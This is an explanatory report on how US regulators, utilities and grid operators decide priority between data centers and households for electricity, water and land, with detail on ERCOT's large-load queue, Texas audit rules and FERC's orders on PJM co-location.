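# Who Gets Priority When Data Centers and Households Compete for Power, Water and Land

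## What is being shared out and who decides

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies have run data centers for decades to host websites, store files and process payments. Artificial intelligence has made the new ones far bigger. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, estimates that a single new site can need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, about as much electricity as 80,000 to 800,000 homes use.

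A data center takes power from the same regional grid as nearby houses and usually buys water from the same local utility. It also occupies land that might have been used for homes. When there is too little for everyone, there has to be a rule for who gets it. In the United States, different bodies set the rules for power, water and land, and they do not have to agree with one another.

### Four meanings of priority

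People who argue over whether households or data centers "come first" may be arguing about four different things.

Priority depends partly on the order of connection. A large new user applies to the utility and joins an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting to be studied and connected to the grid. Users who connect early get the existing capacity, and later applicants may have to wait for a new line. A single house almost never has to wait in this queue, but the local substation may not have enough spare capacity for a new housing development.

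Priority can also mean being the last to lose service. When supply falls short, a grid operator or water utility may order some users to cut back, which is called curtailment. In a more serious emergency, a grid operator may tell utilities to disconnect whole groups of customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called load shedding.

Priority can also be financial, when a user pays less than the costs it causes and other customers make up the difference. For example, a data center is given priority over a family that pays every month toward a substation only the data center needed. This form of priority is harder to recognize because nobody loses power.

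Finally, a data center takes up land where nobody will build houses for a long time, and its neighbors live with whatever noise and traffic it brings.

A user can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. A data center that agrees to switch off during the hours of the year when power is scarcest may connect well before one that insists on firm service, meaning power that the supplier must plan to provide at all times. In exchange, it has lower priority in a shortage. A household may be very well protected against losing power and still pay for equipment it does not use.

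### Why power runs short for hours and connections take years

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount the site uses over time, and equals one megawatt drawn for one hour. National totals are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a million megawatt-hours, and large capacities in gigawatts (GW), each a thousand megawatts.

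*Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025) puts the data center industry's load factor at Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electric utility, at about 90%, meaning that average draw is about 90% of peak draw. At that load factor, a data center that peaks at 100 MW would use 100 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours, or roughly 788,000 MWh a year. Household demand is much less steady. EPRI compares a 100 MW site with 80,000 homes, which works out to a yearly average of 1.25 kW per home. On a hot evening, with the air conditioning running, the same homes can draw several times as much.

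Utilities need enough plants and reserves to meet peak load, which the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) defines in *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) as the highest demand in a day, month or season, even if it lasts only 15 minutes. For most of the year, some of this equipment has capacity to spare, so power shortages usually occur only in the hours of highest demand, on a very hot afternoon or a freezing morning. Demand in those hours is rising in the part of the grid that covers Virginia, where, by EIA's count, 32 of the 50 highest hourly loads between 2019 and 2025 occurred in 2025.

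Connections are slow for a different reason. EPRI notes that a developer can open a data center within a few years, but the plants, lines and substations to supply it often take far longer to build. A developer may therefore have to wait until the next decade for a connection, even in a region with plenty of electricity on an average day.

The capacity a developer requests is also different from the power a site uses. Operators request a margin for backup equipment and maintenance, and *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers use only around 50% of their interconnection capacity on average. This is consistent with Blackwell's 90% load factor, which compares average use with the site's own peak rather than with the size of its connection. Together, the two figures imply that a site with a 100 MW connection might average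 50 MW and peak at about 56 MW. This is rough arithmetic, and Smith and colleagues warn that nobody has documented the utilization rate well. Still, the gap is large enough that a headline about "a 100-megawatt data center" leaves the burden on the grid quite uncertain.

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it across a region, and a lower-voltage distribution network of poles, cables and transformers delivers it along residential streets. The largest data centers generally connect at high voltage, often through their own substations, so they compete with households for generation and transmission more than for local distribution.

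Any of the layers can be the scarce one. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, transmission was scarce, so another power plant two states away would not have helped customers there. Dominion Energy's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025) predicted unusually fast sales growth for 2026 because new infrastructure would remove a temporary transmission constraint in the county.

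### Water that comes back and water that does not

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which many data centers remove by evaporating water, at least on hot days. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish water withdrawal, which is everything a user takes from a river, reservoir or aquifer, from consumptive use, which is the part that does not return. They estimate that data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with roughly 12% for other users of public water systems. For every 100 gallons withdrawn, a data center returns about 25, while a typical user returns about 88, mostly through the sewer and a treatment plant, and the next town downstream can use that water.

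Timing makes the difference larger. Water systems, like grids, have to meet demand on the highest day of the year. Engineers use a peaking factor, which is a user's highest daily use divided by its average. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), which relies heavily on Han and colleagues for its figures, gives a range of 1.5 to 2.5 for typical users and 3 to more than 30 for data centers. The top of that range comes from a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that requested 700,000 gallons for its peak day and expected to average 23,000 gallons a day. The site's annual use is tiny, but the town needs enough pumps, pipes and treatment capacity to supply the peak day.

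A town short of that capacity cannot easily borrow it from elsewhere because, as Han and colleagues put it, there is no "national reservoir". About 3,000 power utilities share regional transmission networks, whereas water supply is divided among some 50,000 community systems, about 40,000 of which serve 3,300 people or fewer. In the most recent federal survey of spare treatment capacity, from 2006, systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day to spare. Evaporative cooling for servers drawing 100 MW needs a peak allocation of roughly 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. The survey's age makes this comparison only indicative, though Han and colleagues think spare capacity is similar or tighter now. When a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority answered that "we just don't have the water".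 Finding a new source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more.

Dry cooling, which works somewhat like a car radiator, lets a data center avoid evaporating water but uses more electricity. Han and colleagues cite company disclosures that water-cooled sites use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. A water utility that refuses to supply a data center may therefore add to the load on the grid on the afternoons when households need power most, and the utility has no duty to ask the grid operator first.

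Data centers also seldom hold a water right, the legal entitlement under state law to take water from a river or an aquifer. The local utility holds the right or permit, and the data center buys water from it under a contract. Data centers hold no withdrawal permits in the basin of the Potomac, the river that supplies Washington, according to *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026) by the Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB), which coordinates water supply there. As customers, they fall outside the existing rules on consumptive use, which bind those who take water directly. Their access to water depends on the utility's terms, which can guarantee little. Loudoun Water, for instance, allocates capacity in its system of reclaimed water (treated wastewater that it sells for cooling and irrigation) at its sole discretion.

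### Land

Cities and counties control land use mostly through zoning codes, local laws that divide their territory into districts and list what owners may build in each. If the list for an industrial district includes data centers, an owner there can build one by right, which means planning staff check the drawings against the code and no elected body votes. If the code allows data centers only under conditions, or leaves them out, the developer needs a special permit or a rezoning, which normally requires a public hearing and a vote. Neither route requires the local government to show that there is enough power or water, but the vote can still commit the water utility to serving the project. Loudoun Water's *Data Centers and Impacts of Water Supply* describes the utility's task as being ready to serve whatever development the county plans and approves, so in Loudoun the land decision comes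 before the water infrastructure.

### Who decides what

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divided authority over electricity between the federal government and the states, as NASEO, the association of state energy officials, explains. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which holds the federal share, says it regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which one company sells power to another for resale. It does not regulate retail sales to consumers, approve the construction of power plants, or supervise city-owned utilities and most rural cooperatives. An archived FERC page, *Timeline History FERC and the States*, lists retail prices, utility territories, service standards and the approval of new plants and lines as state responsibilities. Water and land are largely matters for state and local government.

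| Body | What it decides | Kind of priority at stake |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Terms and rates for interstate transmission and wholesale power | Connection, cost |
| State utility commission | Retail rates, utility territories, standards of service | Connection, loss, cost |
| Grid operator | Day-to-day running of a regional grid and its markets, under approved rules | Connection, loss |
| Electric utility | Contracts with customers, local wires, which circuits to disconnect | Connection, loss |
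| State water agency or court | Rights and permits to take water | Loss |
| Local water utility | Whether it has capacity for a new customer, and on what terms | Connection, loss, cost |
| City council or county board | Zoning and building permits | Site |

PJM, the largest U.S. grid operator, runs the grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia, but it sells nothing to households and doesn't set their rates. Unlike other grid operators, ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, answers to the Public Utility Commission of Texas on rates and market rules, and FERC has little say.

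Power and water utilities also have different duties. An electric utility with an exclusive territory generally has an obligation to serve, a legal duty to supply the customers in that territory, so it can make a data center wait or pay but cannot easily refuse it. Han and colleagues write that a public water system may refuse a new connection when its uncommitted capacity is too small, even if some existing customers use more than the new one requests.

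The 1935 division between state and federal authority does not fit very large customers well. A data center buys power at retail, which states regulate, but a site the size of a city can force the rebuilding of interstate transmission lines, which fall under FERC. Each side's decisions also affect the other's. Resources for the Future's *FERC 101* points out that FERC does not normally approve new transmission lines, yet influences how many get built because it regulates the rates through which companies recover the cost. FERC restated the division in a December 2025 order on co-location, in which a data center is built at a power plant and takes power there directly. Day Pitney's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Orders Major PJM Tariff Reforms for Co-Located Load* (2025) reports that FERC left retail sales and rate design to the states but kept authority over the power plant's own connection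 to the interstate grid. The law firm expects FERC to claim authority over some large customers' connections too, where they tie directly into interstate lines.

The boundary between federal and state authority can decide a case. The grid operator PJM wanted to curtail large loads (single sites whose demand exceeds a set threshold) if they arrived without matching new generation. In effect, that would have put many new data centers behind existing customers in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). So a rule that might have favored households failed partly because the wrong body had written it. FERC is still pressing grid operators for new rules through orders it issued in June 2026. Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues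 (2026), in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation*, read those orders as leaving the core retail questions to the states.

### How much data centers use now

Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centers, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is an average draw of about 22 GW, which corresponds to about 44 GW of grid connections at the 50% utilization they assume. EIA's higher figure of 7% is servers' share of commercial-sector electricity in 2025, which excludes electricity used by homes and factories.

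EPRI estimates that data centers use more than 25% of Virginia's electricity, and *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, finds no other state above 20%. Data centers make up a smaller share of peak demand. Blackwell (2026) told PJM that Dominion's data centers drew 4 GW at the 2025 coincident peak, when demand across the whole system was highest. EIA puts that year's summer peak for the Dominion zone, PJM's name for the area, at 23.9 GW, so data centers made up about a sixth of it. The share is lower at the peak partly because servers run through the night and the mild months, while household demand is concentrated in extreme weather. A sixth is probably too low, because Blackwell counts only Dominion's own customers and other utilities also serve data centers in the zone.

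Dominion has 2.8 million electric customers, but its data center business has only 54, by Blackwell's count. Seven of those accounted for 72% of data center demand in 2025. If one of the seven changes its plans, the effect on the grid can be larger than that of any change in a whole suburb's use.

*Data Center Expansion in Virginia* cites an estimate that data centers use only about 0.3% of the national public water supply. Around Washington, ICPRB finds that they account for 1% of withdrawals but 9% of consumptive use, rising to as much as 12% in summer. They consume about 4 million gallons on an average day and about 15 million on a peak day. ICPRB calls the present impact modest, and roughly 40% of the facilities use air cooling alone. But their water use peaks when residents are watering their lawns and the Potomac is at its lowest. The river is the only source of drinking water for the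 District of Columbia and neighboring Arlington County.

These local figures matter more than the national ones because nobody allocates power or water nationally. A water utility in Loudoun County has to meet local demand on the hottest day in July, and low data center use in Vermont doesn't help it. Electricity is shared over a wider area than water. PJM's members share generation, so a shortage that begins with demand in Virginia can reach households in New Jersey. Even so, individual regulators decide on specific requests. The requests before Dominion totaled 70,000 MW in February 2026, nearly three times the highest load it had ever served (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*).

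## Finding out how much demand is real

A utility's list of power requests, such as the 70,000 MW pending at Dominion, is a poor guide to how much power it will have to supply. Requesting power costs little compared with building a data center, so developers request power for more projects than they build.

Every priority rule still depends on a count of how much demand is real. A utility that serves applicants in order of application may reserve substation capacity for a data center that is never built, while a housing developer further down the list waits for an upgrade. A rule that puts households first in a shortage offers them little comfort if the shortage happened because planners had dismissed data centers that turned out to be real.

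### Duplicates, speculators and the cost of guessing wrong

A company that wants one data center may apply to several utilities and build wherever it can get power soonest. Suppose it wants 500 MW and applies in three places. If each utility adds the request to its forecast, regional planners see 1,500 MW of demand, 1,000 MW more than the company wants. None of the utilities has made an obvious mistake, since the company might build in any of the three places. Only someone who can see all three applications can remove the duplicates.

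Other applicants have no customer and no financing. They want a place in the interconnection queue because a grid connection makes land more valuable. In Texas, applicants once had to submit only an information form to join the queue, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy, grid regulators are close*. Genuine developers also inflate the total demand by requesting extra capacity they may never use.

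An inflated forecast costs money because utilities commit to equipment years before they expect the demand to arrive. If a utility builds a line for a data center that then goes elsewhere, the remaining customers may have to pay for it. Grid operators also use forecasts in capacity auctions, where they buy commitments to supply power in a future year. They buy enough to cover forecast demand plus a reserve, so overstated demand raises the amount they buy and, when supply is tight, the price of all the capacity.

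A forecast that is too low leads to shortages, because power plants and lines take longer to build than data centers. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025) reported that ERCOT gained about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025 and expected another 9 GW in early 2026. If planners leave 20 GW of data centers out of the forecast and they get built, adding enough capacity to supply them may take a couple of years at that pace.

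PJM, the grid operator, had intended to buy 6,800 MW of power in a one-time "backstop" purchase. Utilities in the region then lowered their demand forecasts, and the amount fell by about 91%, to perhaps 630 MW. The reduction is roughly one and a half times what all of Dominion's data centers drew at the 2025 peak. If PJM had bought the power before the forecasts changed, customers could have paid for supply that nobody needed. But the new figure is also a forecast, and if it is too low, the same customers will be exposed to the shortage PJM was trying to prevent.

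### How big the Texas queue is

Latitude Media reports that ERCOT's queue of large loads grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025. The *Large Load Update* (2025) from Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the ERCOT region, shows the queue growing from just under 72 GW to more than 200 GW in 11 months. The queue roughly tripled or nearly quadrupled in about a year, depending on which starting figure is right.

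The 2026 counts are harder to reconcile. Several come from two presentations that ERCOT's chief executive gave to a Texas Senate committee in April and July, both titled *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026). ERCOT (2026) published another in a June public explainer, and Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* took one from ERCOT's monthly report for April.

| Date in 2026 | Gigawatts | What the figure covers | Source |
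|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | About 410 | Large loads seeking connection | Vegas |
| April monthly report | 445.8 | The large-load queue | Data Center Frontier |
| June 18 | More than 438 | New requests from large users | ERCOT |
| June | About 474 | Large loads seeking connection | Vegas |
| July 28 | About 498 | All 688 projects that ERCOT sorted by eligibility for its first group study | Vegas |
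| July 28 | About 205 | The projects among those 688 that appeared eligible | Vegas |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from their dates. The June 18 figure is lower than the April report's, probably because the explainer reused an older count. The July total of 498 GW is a month newer than the 474 GW that politicians and reporters usually quote. It may also include some sites that already take power, since ERCOT sorted those for the study too.

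The 205 GW figure covers 326 projects that, by July 10, had the required engineering studies and had sent ERCOT a dynamic model, a simulation of how the site would behave on the grid. It is not the size of the whole queue in October 2025, which was also about 205 GW. Of the other projects, 315 (274 GW) had no qualifying study, and 47 (20 GW) had a study but no model. So projects representing more than half the capacity in the queue had not completed the basic engineering work, though some of them may just be new.

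Even the number of projects varies by source. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* gives 1,800, while ERCOT's figure is 688. The 1,800 may have come from ERCOT's separate queue for power plants and batteries, which had 1,949 active requests at the end of June.

No one can predict future demand from any of these totals. As a rough illustration, suppose developers build a tenth of the 474 GW and each site peaks at 56% of its connection, the figure implied by the utilization and load factors in the previous section. The new load would then peak at about 27 GW. If they build three-tenths, it would peak at about 80 GW, nearly as much as ERCOT's total peak demand of 85.5 GW in August 2023. Texas could probably plan for 27 GW with effort, but 80 GW would require building almost a second grid.

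Outside analysts have not narrowed the range much. In June the energy data firm Enverus expected only 55 projects, totaling 21.7 GW, to enter ERCOT's first group study (Haubert 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). Six weeks later ERCOT's preliminary list of eligible projects was more than nine times as large. Enverus looked at only 197 projects and tried to judge which were ready, whereas ERCOT listed those with the right studies and models on file.

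### What developers have to prove

Texas lawmakers responded to the growing queue by passing Senate Bill 6 in 2025. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) applies the law's connection standards through its rule 25.194. The standards cover large loads, which in Texas generally means sites of 75 MW or more, and they make connection requests more expensive and harder to fake.

The developer first pays for a screening study, for which the law sets a minimum fee of $100,000. For a 500 MW site, that is $200 per megawatt. The fee helps pay the engineers but is unlikely to deter anyone planning a project that large.

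The next test is site control, a legal claim to the land. In a presentation to the PUCT, ERCOT (2026) said it accepts a deed, lease, purchase agreement or option agreement as evidence. An option is a right to buy the land later and costs far less than the land itself, so a speculator can still pass this test at several sites at once.

The rules require developers to report on permits, backup generation and how they plan to buy power, and to disclose any substantially similar request they are pursuing. ERCOT can compare these disclosures with other requests in its own queue to catch duplicates, but it cannot check them against applications in Virginia or Ohio. Even within Texas, it may not recognize that two applications come from the same developer if the companies filing them have different names. When a project relies on an affiliated company to qualify, ERCOT can ask for organization charts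 and ownership documents.

The most expensive requirement is financial security, a guarantee such as a letter of credit that the utility can draw on if the developer does not meet its obligations. ERCOT requires $50,000 per megawatt for the first group study, or $25 million for a 500 MW site. A developer that applied for the same 500 MW in three places within ERCOT would have to put up $75 million. Jessie Horn, senior counsel at the PUCT, called the requirement an incentive to "rightsize" a project, Inside Climate News reported. Cutting a request from 500 MW to 300 MW, for example, would reduce the security by $10 million.

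Security is an imperfect test of whether a project is real because it partly measures how much money the applicant has. A large technology company can afford $25 million to keep an option open at a site it may never use, while a smaller developer with a firm customer may struggle to raise that amount. Requiring more security would discourage more of the projects that may never be built, but it would also give the richest companies a greater advantage in the queue.

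ERCOT asks for more from some developers who want their projects treated as "base load", meaning demand that the study takes as given. Depending on the category, they may have to attest that they have ordered equipment with long delivery times, signed binding contracts with builders and confirmed who will use the power. A speculator hoping to sell the site to a technology company would probably find the last hardest, because the site has no user yet.

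These rules have already removed many projects. By August ERCOT had reviewed 290 dynamic models and found only about 18% acceptable on first review, though developers had 24 days to fix the problems. It had also received 41 requests for exceptions. ERCOT did not plan to advance the 21 requests about the requirement for a qualifying study or the one for a full exemption from financial security, but it was willing to consider nine about the deadline for posting security.

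Still, the projects that appeared eligible in July totaled more than twice the highest demand ERCOT had ever served. Much of the evidence behind them was also weak, because developers could meet several requirements with a sworn statement instead of the contract or purchase order itself.

### Governor Abbott's audit

In April 2026 the PUCT released a survey it had developed with the Texas Water Development Board. It asked data center operators how much water and electricity they used, how they cooled their servers and whether they had their own power source. According to Inside Climate News, only 28 companies answered.

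Governor Greg Abbott cited the missing answers in an August 3 letter to the heads of the PUCT and ERCOT (Abbott, 2026). He ordered them to verify and audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process before approving any more, and to deny a connection to any project that did not comply. He wrote that the state's appropriations act required the survey and that regulators could not make fully informed decisions without the data.

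The governor also told the agencies to find out:

- what tax breaks, grants or other public money each project receives or expects
- how much electricity it will use in a year and at its peak, and how much it will generate on site
- how much water it will use in a year and at its peak, where the water will come from and what kind of cooling it will use
- what it will do about noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
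- who owns and controls it

Most of these questions are useful for deciding whether a real project should go ahead, and on what terms, but do little to establish whether a project is real. The request for peak water use is especially useful because an annual total can hide the peak. The ownership question could help ERCOT find duplicates.

The same day, ERCOT delayed the final classification of projects for its first group study, known as Batch Zero, and paused permission for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to switch on. Seventeen large loads, with an eventual peak of 6.6 GW, were waiting only for that permission.

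The pause was narrower than it sounded. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) points out that it was not a moratorium on development, so companies could keep building. Weber's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the pause also excluded projects already approved, sites that supply their own power and the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. Sites between 25 and 75 MW could also keep connecting. ERCOT's April list had 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of that size, totaling 8.8 GW, which was more than the 17 large projects ERCOT was holding back.

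In July, ERCOT was already planning to check developers' claims for a sample of projects between then and April 2027. The audit extended the check to every large load in Batch Zero that had not yet switched on, and moved it earlier. ERCOT can now ask for the purchase orders, contracts and bank confirmations behind the sworn statements, and it planned to inspect some sites that were due to switch on before April 2027. Developers can explain inconsistencies, but those that fail verification or don't respond lose their place in the study, which gives them a much stronger reason to answer than the April survey did.

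The questions about water, subsidies and neighbors went into a separate community impact review, which also covers the sites between 25 and 75 MW. In September ERCOT said it would survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026). By then it had told utilities which projects it was including in Batch Zero, provided the projects passed verification (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026).

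ERCOT plans to file both reports on December 10, 2026, a week before the PUCT meets to discuss them. On December 1, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page listed the verification questionnaires, the latest revised in mid-October, but no results, so it is not yet known how much of the 205 GW will remain after verification.

The audit has delayed ERCOT's planning. Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the PUCT in August that the Batch Zero study would not be ready by its April 2027 deadline, Utility Dive (2026) reported. ERCOT also postponed its long-term load forecast, which delays its assessment of whether the grid will have enough power. ERCOT argues that waiting will make the forecast more accurate because it will be built on verified projects. That seems right, provided the forecast is finished before the data centers already under construction start drawing power.

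Abbott was also running for another term, and the schedule meant that no large data center would get permission to switch on until after the November election. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, called the audit a late response to voters' concerns.

### What residents are not told

Regulators can at least demand documents, but residents often cannot find out which company is behind a project or how much power and water it will need. The Texas Tribune has reported that developers use nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to keep the details of their deals from the public. In a typical nondisclosure agreement, local officials or a utility promise to keep a project's details secret while they negotiate with the developer.

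Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy. A landowner who learns that a large technology company is buying may raise the price, and a competitor may learn where the company plans to expand. But residents need to know the projected water and power use to judge whether the town can supply the project. If those numbers come out only after the council has approved the site or the utility has signed a contract, residents have lost their best chance to influence the decision.

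The Texas Tribune found that how much residents can learn about a project depends on whether it seeks tax breaks, whether it needs rezoning or a special permit, and how it will get its power and water. An application for any of these can create a public record. A company that needs no rezoning or special permit and seeks no tax break may leave very little for residents to find.

The Texas audit will close only part of this gap. ERCOT plans to name the projects that did not answer its community impact questions, but only in a confidential version of the report.

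## Deciding who connects to the grid first

Even after a utility has rejected speculative requests, it may have more real ones than it can serve. Some European regulators rank applicants by public need, but in the United States, what the power is for generally doesn't affect an applicant's place in line. A hospital, a steel mill and a data center that want 100 MW at the same substation go through much the same procedure. An applicant can get ahead by applying earlier, being readier to build or, increasingly, bringing its own power plant or accepting interruptions.

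### From application to power

In *Planning for Large Loads in New England* (2026), Al McBride, who heads system planning at the region's grid operator, describes three phases in a large project. The developer first asks the local utility whether a connection looks feasible. The developer then files a formal application and signs an agreement for a system impact study. If it decides to go ahead, it signs construction contracts and starts making payments.

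In the study, engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid at its busiest. They then remove a major line or power plant from the model and check whether the rest of the grid can still carry the load. If a line would overload, the utility designs a network upgrade, such as a new line or a larger transformer. The developer usually can't get full power until the slowest upgrade is finished.

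New homes go through a different process from large loads. If 4,000 homes each draw 5 kW on the hottest evening, the development needs 20 MW, well below the 50 MW at which many large-load rules begin. The utility normally includes such growth in its ordinary forecast, so the homebuilder doesn't need a transmission study. But this also means the utility may not have reserved capacity for those particular homes. If it promises a substation's last spare capacity to a data center before the homebuilder asks for service, the homes may have to wait for another transformer.

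Grid capacity reserved for a data center can sit idle while other customers wait. A data center often fills up over several years, so one with a 300 MW connection might draw only 50 MW in its first year. The utility could lend the unused capacity to another industrial site that agreed to give it back. It couldn't reasonably lend it to houses, because it would have to disconnect the residents when the data center expanded.

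Utilities used to manage grid connections by themselves, whatever the size of the load. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit that studies grid engineering, looked at current practice in several regions and argues that large loads now call for more coordination with grid operators (ESIG, 2026). That coordination can be loose, as it is at the grid operator PJM, which has no interconnection queue for loads and relies on utilities to report large additions for its demand forecast (PJM, 2026). Twelve utilities had just presented their additions when PJM explained this process in September. PJM can question those numbers, but a developer's place in line depends on the local utility.

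### Ways to order the applicants

Suppose the lines and substations around a town can carry another 300 MW at the busiest hour. Developer A applied first, for 300 MW, but has no tenant and little money. Developer B applied later, for 200 MW, and has its land, permits and financing. Developer C applied last, for 250 MW, and is willing to cut its use when the grid is full. A homebuilder needs 20 MW.

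Under first come, first served, A gets all 300 MW. The homes can still connect if the utility has held back 20 MW for ordinary growth, but everyone else waits for a new line. A's lack of a tenant may not become a problem until A misses a payment, perhaps years later. The utility then has to redo B's study, because it assumed that A would be there. The rule is simple and leaves little room for favoritism, but it rewards developers for applying early and asking for too much.

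In a group study, the utility looks at all three data centers together. Their requests total 750 MW and the grid has 300 MW to spare, so the utility can design one set of upgrades for the missing 450 MW and divide the cost among the three. That is usually cheaper than designing three sets in a row. But if A withdraws after the study, the upgrades may be the wrong size, and B and C may face a second study or a larger bill.

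Readiness rules are meant to remove A before it can do this damage. FERC has already adopted such rules for power plants. ISO New England's *ISO-NE, NEPOOL, transmission owners file interconnection process changes with FERC* describes a move from a serial, first-come queue to "first-ready, first-served" group studies. If the utility applied the same approach to the three data centers, A would fail to post its security and drop out. B would get its 200 MW, and C could take the remaining 100 MW. The homebuilder would get no capacity unless the utility had set some aside.

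Flexible service reduces the demand the grid must meet at its busiest hour. B's 200 MW and the homes' 20 MW then leave 80 MW for C, which cuts its other 170 MW or generates it on site. At most other times, C can run at full power. This is the only rule that lets everyone connect without waiting for a new line. It works only if C cuts back when required and B and the homebuilder don't grow faster than expected.

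A developer that brings a power plant can also ease the shortage, depending on where the plant is. A plant beside C's site reduces the power that has to come into town, while one 200 miles away adds to the region's supply but doesn't relieve the full line.

### Whether anyone may refuse a data center

An electric utility's obligation to serve covers data centers and households alike, so it usually cannot refuse a data center just because the town would rather have homes. This duty is easier to meet when demand grows slowly. AES Ohio, a utility in PJM's territory, forecasts more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, enough to nearly triple its current peak, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). When demand grows that fast, the duty to supply new customers can conflict with the duty to keep service reliable for everyone else.

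A grid operator has no such obligation, but it is responsible for reliability. In November 2025, PJM's Independent Market Monitor, a company that watches PJM's markets for problems, filed a complaint asking FERC to determine that this responsibility allowed PJM to deny transmission service to large loads it could not reliably serve. The monitor had earlier proposed a queue in which large loads would wait until there was enough generation and transmission for them. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that FERC rejected the complaint on March 23.

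FERC found that the monitor had not shown that PJM would violate any legal requirement if it lacked the authority to refuse data centers. It said reliability standards require PJM to work out how much capacity it needs and identify shortfalls, but not to fix them. FERC added that it was not dismissing "the gravity of the issues". The decision left unsettled whether PJM must connect every data center regardless of supply or may refuse some.

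Consumer advocates from five states had supported the monitor. They argued that PJM's review of utilities' connection requests is little more than a formality unless PJM can reject loads. New Jersey's utility regulator said states could not handle the problem alone, because a large load in one state can raise costs and weaken reliability in another.

Power plant owners, utilities and data center companies, most of which stand to gain from more connections, opposed the complaint. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, which don't stand to gain, also opposed it. They found the request too vague and thought it would interfere with the states' authority and with PJM's ability to keep other customers from paying data centers' costs. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed that PJM had no good way to manage the growth but opposed "rationing" connections. He wanted PJM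 to bring new power plants online faster and encourage data centers to be flexible.

The monitor's queue would have been the most direct protection for existing households. But PJM would have had to decide whom to refuse using forecasts of supply and demand that have been unstable. The planned backstop purchase, for example, recently shrank by about 91%. PJM might have kept out data centers that the region could in fact have supplied, along with any factories big enough to count as large loads.

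PJM's board preferred to let data centers connect and curtail power to those that did not bring their own capacity. Howland reported FERC's rejection of most of that plan in October. PJM therefore has no settled authority to refuse a large load for lack of generation, and no approved version of the plan that was meant to make refusal unnecessary.

### Data centers beside power plants

A data center built at a power plant may need very little from the grid on most days and a great deal when the plant breaks down. On December 18, 2025, FERC found that PJM's tariff, the document containing its approved rates and terms, did not say clearly enough how to treat these sites. It ordered PJM to offer three kinds of transmission service, which FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) sums up. They are easiest to compare for a 500 MW data center beside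 a 400 MW plant:

- **Interim non-firm service** is for a customer that wants ordinary network service, under which the grid is ready to supply all 500 MW if the plant fails. That may require new lines. Until they are in service, the data center can use whatever the existing network has to spare, and PJM can interrupt it.
- **Firm contract demand** lets the customer reserve a fixed amount, say 100 MW. PJM plans the grid for 100 MW instead of 500. If the plant fails, the data center has to cut its draw to 100 MW or start its backup generators.
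- **Non-firm contract demand** also has a fixed limit, but without the guarantee. The data center draws power up to the limit when the grid has room and has to stop when it does not.

The contract services could spare households a long wait for upgrades and some of the cost, because the utility can build for a smaller demand. The danger is that the data center might not cut back in the seconds after the plant fails, which would put 400 MW of extra demand on lines not designed to carry it.

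The services also concern the use of the network, not the total supply of power. If the 400 MW plant is an old one that used to supply the region, other customers lose that supply once the data center takes the plant's output, even if the data center never draws from the grid. A new plant does not create this problem.

FERC revised the arrangement on June 18, 2026, setting certain rates and terms for the three services after written arguments. It accepted some of PJM's draft rules and rejected others, set aside part of its December order, and gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to file again. It also addressed penalties, curtailment procedures and customers that might switch repeatedly in and out of firm contract demand.

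An AI company might pay a modest fine rather than shut down its data center, because an hour of computing may be worth more to it than an hour of electricity is to anyone else on the line. Equipment that physically limits the data center's power draw would protect the neighbors better than a fine.

### The orders of June 18, 2026

On the same day, FERC addressed large loads in general by issuing a separate show-cause order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates: PJM, ISO New England, MISO in the Midwest and part of the South, SPP in the central states, CAISO in California and NYISO in New York. FERC told each operator that its existing tariff appeared unjust or unreasonable, and ordered it to defend the tariff or explain how to fix it.

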